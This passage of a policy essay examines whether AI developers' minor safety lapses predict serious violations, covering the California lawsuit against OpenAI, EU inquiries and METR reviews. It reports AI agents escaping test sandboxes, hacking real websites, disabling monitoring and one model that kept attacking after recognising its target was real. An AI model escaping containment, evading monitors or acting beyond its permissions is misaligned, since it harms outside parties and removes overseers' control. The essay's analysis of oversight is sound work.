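Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left them with access. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had exploited previously unknown flaws to get out. The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic has an interest in drawing it, and one of its models kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic said it was in talks with METR about an independent review with access to all the transcripts.

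KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the law's "critical safety incidents" involve an injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and doesn't happen during a test designed to elicit such behaviour. KQED takes the exception for tests to cover OpenAI's, but this is debatable because they were designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

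As of KQED's July report, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only major developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Other developers may have had no such incidents, or may not have looked for them or reported them. Transluce, an outside research group, also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

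### The California lawsuit and the European inquiries

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The reported claims are for unfair business practices and public nuisance, not for breaking SB 53.

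The complaint alleges that OpenAI had made public only 27 cases of losing control of its agents during tests, although it admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. These counts don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, and no court has tested the claim.

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It is also seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If the court counted 80 violations, for example, these penalties would total only $400,000, so the order and the profits probably matter more.

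Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every major AI developer had identified. The complaint does rely partly on OpenAI's own publications, including its disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

European regulators have not yet gone as far. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins, and in early December it said it was still assessing their replies. It may open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), and could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers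 incidents during internal tests.

### When developers held back

Developers have also accepted delays for safety. OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In September it gave Astra the highest risk rating in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says this rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. A developer that wanted to avoid those requirements had a reason to choose a lower rating.

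ABC News reports that OpenAI then delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The model was much better at completing tasks but sometimes acted without authorisation.

This delay is the best evidence in the record that a developer will give up something valuable when its own staff raise safety concerns. No regulator is known to have ordered it. But OpenAI made the decision within three months of the Hugging Face break-in, when it was under close public scrutiny, which may have made it more cautious.

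## Does the corporate evidence apply to AI developers' safety conduct?

Nobody has followed a large group of AI developers for long enough to see whether those with minor lapses go on to commit serious violations. Predictions that they will are based on studies of other companies, so their accuracy depends heavily on how closely AI developers resemble those companies. Outsiders most want to know whether a developer will keep its safety commitments when a valuable model reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds and keeping them would mean delaying or abandoning the model.

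### Are the small and large lapses the same kind of act?

Past violations usually predict new ones best when they are similar. Financial advisers tended to repeat the type of offence they had already committed, and small workplace accidents predicted severe ones only when both involved the same hazard.

If a safety report is late because staff underestimated how long it would take to write, the delay has little bearing on how executives would treat a promise that was expensive to keep. But if executives knew the report was unfinished and released the model anyway to avoid losing a week to a competitor, they made a smaller version of the choice they would face at a danger threshold.

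The pressure to release models quickly is the best reason to expect the corporate findings to apply. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher cites, argued in 2024 that developers would discard their safety frameworks "once they become inconvenient". Training a leading model can cost billions of dollars, and Hermle and Leicht doubted that the investors and computing suppliers behind it would tolerate promises that reduce their returns. The same pressure could cause both a late report and a broken promise to pause. Raghunandan's study of wage theft suggests that pressure is most worrying at companies with a bad record, where it seemed to lead to new violations.

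However, a developer gives up much more by keeping its promise at a danger threshold than by finishing a report on time, and breaking that promise could also do much more harm. We can't tell from a record of small lapses whether the temptation to break the promise grows faster than the reasons to keep it.

### Do the same people decide?

Any of many employees can make a report late, and senior executives may not hear about it until a watchdog complains. But a decision to shelve a major model would almost certainly reach the chief executive. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

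Such a decision would also get more attention from the board, staff, regulators and journalists than routine paperwork does, so a company might be careful about large promises even if it is careless about small ones.

Lapses that top executives knew about and accepted are a better guide, especially because those executives tend to stay. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have run OpenAI and Anthropic for years, while the people around them change more often. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over safety concerns, months after the company's lead safeguards researcher left. Financial advisers with clean records were the most likely to leave a firm after its misconduct increased. Two departures don't establish such a pattern at Anthropic, but a chief executive might decide differently once the people who argued for caution have gone.

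### Did earlier lapses have consequences?

Developers have paid very little for their minor lapses. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

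As with other companies, AI developers are more likely to repeat a lapse that carries no penalty, but such a lapse is less useful for predicting how they will behave when much more is at stake.

The break-ins at other organisations had larger consequences. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Anthropic admitted a failure of operational security in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and described the changes it had made over the previous month. It also acknowledged that its models had made excuses for harmful actions and had been willing to take them to complete a narrow task. If these reforms work, lapses from before the summer of 2026 are a poor guide to how either company behaves now. But companies under outside monitors have improved and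 then slipped back when the monitor left, and it is too early to know whether AI developers will do the same.

### Can outsiders compare promises that keep changing?

An outside body writes the accounting rules that US companies must follow, so a false profit figure means much the same thing across companies and years. AI developers write most of their own rules and often revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The company had also changed which dates its reports cover, what it may redact from them and how it reviews them.

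Some of these changes may be sensible. Gallagher mentions the policy writer Dean Ball's view that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards, and a standard that a developer wrote a year ago could be out of date for the same reason. But if the rules change between two releases, a developer can have fewer breaches without becoming more careful.

Counting breaches also penalises developers that promise more. Suppose one developer makes 40 specific promises and breaks two, while another makes five vague ones and breaks none. The first has the worse record but may be much safer. The Future of Life Institute ranked the French company Mistral last of nine developers and urged it to publish a full safety framework. A count of breaches wouldn't reflect the lack of one, because a company can't violate a framework it doesn't have.

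### Is there a serious outcome to predict?

Researchers who study accounting fraud can check their predictions against later SEC cases. For AI developers, the equivalent outcome would be a developer clearly deciding to continue past a danger threshold without the safeguards it had promised. No such case is well established, partly because the leading developers weakened their pause pledges before those pledges were tested. The break-ins were serious, but they resulted from poor containment, not from a decision to break a promise that was expensive to keep.

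The closest thing to a test concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold in the company's policy is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI sped up research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version of its report. It put the most likely factor slightly under two and thought the true figure was probably lower, but called a factor above two "plausible".

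METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

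The August statement may have been correct, so this was not a clear breach. But the public version left out a doubt that would have made the threshold seem closer. The episode is also a weak test of how Anthropic handles a promise that is hard to keep. It had already dropped its pledge to pause, so admitting that it had met a threshold probably had less serious consequences than it once would have.

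Even if serious violations occur, there are too few developers for a precise test. Suppose three of nine developers have bad minor records, and three of the nine later commit a serious violation. If minor records had no predictive value, all three violators would come from the group with bad records only about 1% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence. But at least two of the three would come from that group about 23% of the time, so a nearly perfect prediction could easily be luck. The real evidence would be weaker than these figures suggest, because they assume developers act independently, and developers watch and copy each other.

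### When almost every developer has minor lapses

A warning sign can't distinguish safe developers from dangerous ones if nearly all of them show it. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 developers will later commit a serious violation. Minor lapses are on record for 90% of those 20 and 80% of the other 80.

| | Later serious violation | No serious violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor lapses | 18 | 64 | 82 |
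| No minor lapses | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| All developers | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Learning that a developer has minor lapses raises its estimated risk only from 20% to about 22% (18 of 82). A clean record is more informative, since it lowers the estimate to about 11% (2 of 18), but few developers have one, and some of those records may be clean only because nobody has looked closely.

Four leading developers weakened their pledges to pause. Because all four share this sign, it can't be used to rank them against each other, though differences in what each company changed, and when, might help.

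A warning sign that all companies share can still indicate a problem across the industry. If every driver in a town speeds, an insurer can't use speeding to tell which drivers are riskier, but it might charge them all more. Kedia and colleagues' results suggested that firms in the same industry were responding to something they had in common. Among AI developers, that could be competition. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one, but that no company has committed to stop first.

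### Why silent developers can look safer

A developer that searches for incidents and publishes them will seem worse than an equally careless one that does neither. If one developer has 10 incidents in a year and publishes eight, while another has 20 and publishes two, the first will appear to have four times as many incidents as the second when it actually has half as many.

Anthropic's public record of incidents depends heavily on how the company searched for them. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the review that uncovered its first three break-ins missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they revealed a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Without the first review, its public record might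 have contained none of the four.

Outsiders sometimes find incidents themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published its own report of unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of the institute's 43 test runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not a containment failure at Anthropic. But the institute's report provided evidence about the model that did not depend on the company's willingness to publish.

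Journalists have also found cases. Mission Local writes that Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents took over a German website. Meta has since disclosed incidents of its own.

A company's disclosures are also evidence of how it behaves, though it can choose what to admit. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several mistakes covered in Anthropic's August report, including one in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Outsiders who hold each admission against the company give its competitors a reason not to disclose their own mistakes. But if outsiders give full credit for every admission, a company could publish small mistakes to distract from larger ones.

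A fairer comparison would use evidence that every developer has to produce, such as the date of a safety report or the results of the same outside test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to this by assessing the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. All four took part voluntarily, so the report provides no comparison with developers that might have refused.

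### What did METR's reviews establish?

An outside reviewer can find errors that the public would miss. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on an internal survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release.

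Reviewers have more trouble establishing what a model can't do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably could not fully automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. For a later version, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the published summary.

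Developers have also controlled what reviewers could see or publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

METR had much more access for its November study of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's account of why it reached its published conclusions.

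METR's investigation at OpenAI left out the questions that matter most for predicting the company's conduct. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and read agents' transcripts and messages. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether managers ignored warnings. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that the report hardly discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures".

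METR's investigators also wrote that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders. This worry affected some of their choices in drafting and editing the report, but they stood by its conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months, to look for the root causes of an incident and check whether the developer's fixes address them.

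*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. According to the editor Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, and has no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

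Gyges is right that METR has no power to stop Anthropic from doing anything, including committing a serious violation. But outsiders who want to predict a developer's conduct mainly need honest information, and METR has published findings that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid.

### Critics and defenders of the inference

Gallagher argues that when safety commitments conflict with releasing a model, "the commitments seem to give way". This reasonably describes several of the Midas Project's cases, but the group looks for broken promises, so its list leaves out those that developers kept. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which came after the article was published, is a counterexample. If competition is the main cause, as Gallagher suggests, the argument gives more reason to worry about every developer than to single out those with the most lapses.

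Calvin made a more specific case against Anthropic in October, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its nine complaints. They include the dropped pledge to pause, the thin framework Anthropic wrote to satisfy SB 53, and a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed the break-ins on a misconfiguration and not on the models' goals. Others concern ordinary business for an AI company, such as deals for $500 billion of computing power, rather than lapses.

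Amodei replied that Anthropic's sacrifices for safety far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. These included supporting SB 53 when that was politically risky, strict safeguards against biological weapons, delaying the Mythos model and a clash with the US Department of War. Amodei accepted that the company had handled some things badly, but Mowshowitz takes the reply to mean that a company shouldn't expect to avoid every mistake.

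Amodei has a good point about cost. Giving up a valuable contract on principle is better evidence that a company will keep expensive promises than filing reports on time. Mowshowitz agrees that such actions cost Anthropic a great deal, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations compelled it to take them.

None of the examples shows what Anthropic would do if safety required it to fall behind its competitors. Amodei's strategy is to raise standards across the industry by example, which he says works far better if Anthropic is among the leaders. A company with that strategy can give up a contract and remain a leader, but a long pause would threaten the strategy itself, so executives who sincerely care about safety could still find reasons not to pause.

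The argument that some mistakes are inevitable works best if the mistakes are random, because random mistakes should make a company look worse than it is about as often as better. The miscounted survey answer, the confident public statement about research speed and the letter to Congress all seem to have erred in Anthropic's favour. Three random mistakes would all do so one time in eight, and critics are less likely to notice mistakes that make Anthropic look worse, so the pattern is only a weak sign of bias.

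### Which lapses are most informative?

The most informative lapses closely resemble the serious violation that outsiders fear. In these lapses, senior leaders knowingly break a clear rule that is in force, for commercial gain, when following it would burden the company. Suppose 30% of later serious violators have a lapse like this on record, compared with 10% of other developers. Finding one would then raise a 20% risk of a serious violation to about 43%, compared with 22% for minor lapses in general.

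xAI's release of a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying comes close, although xAI disputes that the limit applied. Hiding or distorting a test result to stay below a threshold would be even more informative, because a developer could use the same method to avoid its most expensive promises. So would weakening a rule shortly before it would have blocked a release, even though a revision is not technically a breach.

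Results that repeatedly fall just inside a limit also deserve attention, as do profits that always beat the forecast by a cent. Gallagher notes one such result, which proves little by itself: a later xAI model scored 49% on the lying test, just under the 50% limit.

Repeating a lapse after a warning matters more than the number of lapses. A developer that publishes one safety report late and the next three on time has probably fixed the problem. If it keeps releasing models before their reports are ready, despite public complaints, its leaders have probably decided that keeping their promise to publish on time isn't worth delaying a release.

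A single late report or missing table is among the least informative lapses, particularly if the developer had already done the tests. A breach that depends on a disputed reading of an ambiguous rule is also weak evidence, unless the developer always chooses the reading that lets it release the model. An incident that a developer voluntarily found, disclosed and fixed may even be a good sign, provided outsiders can check the fix.
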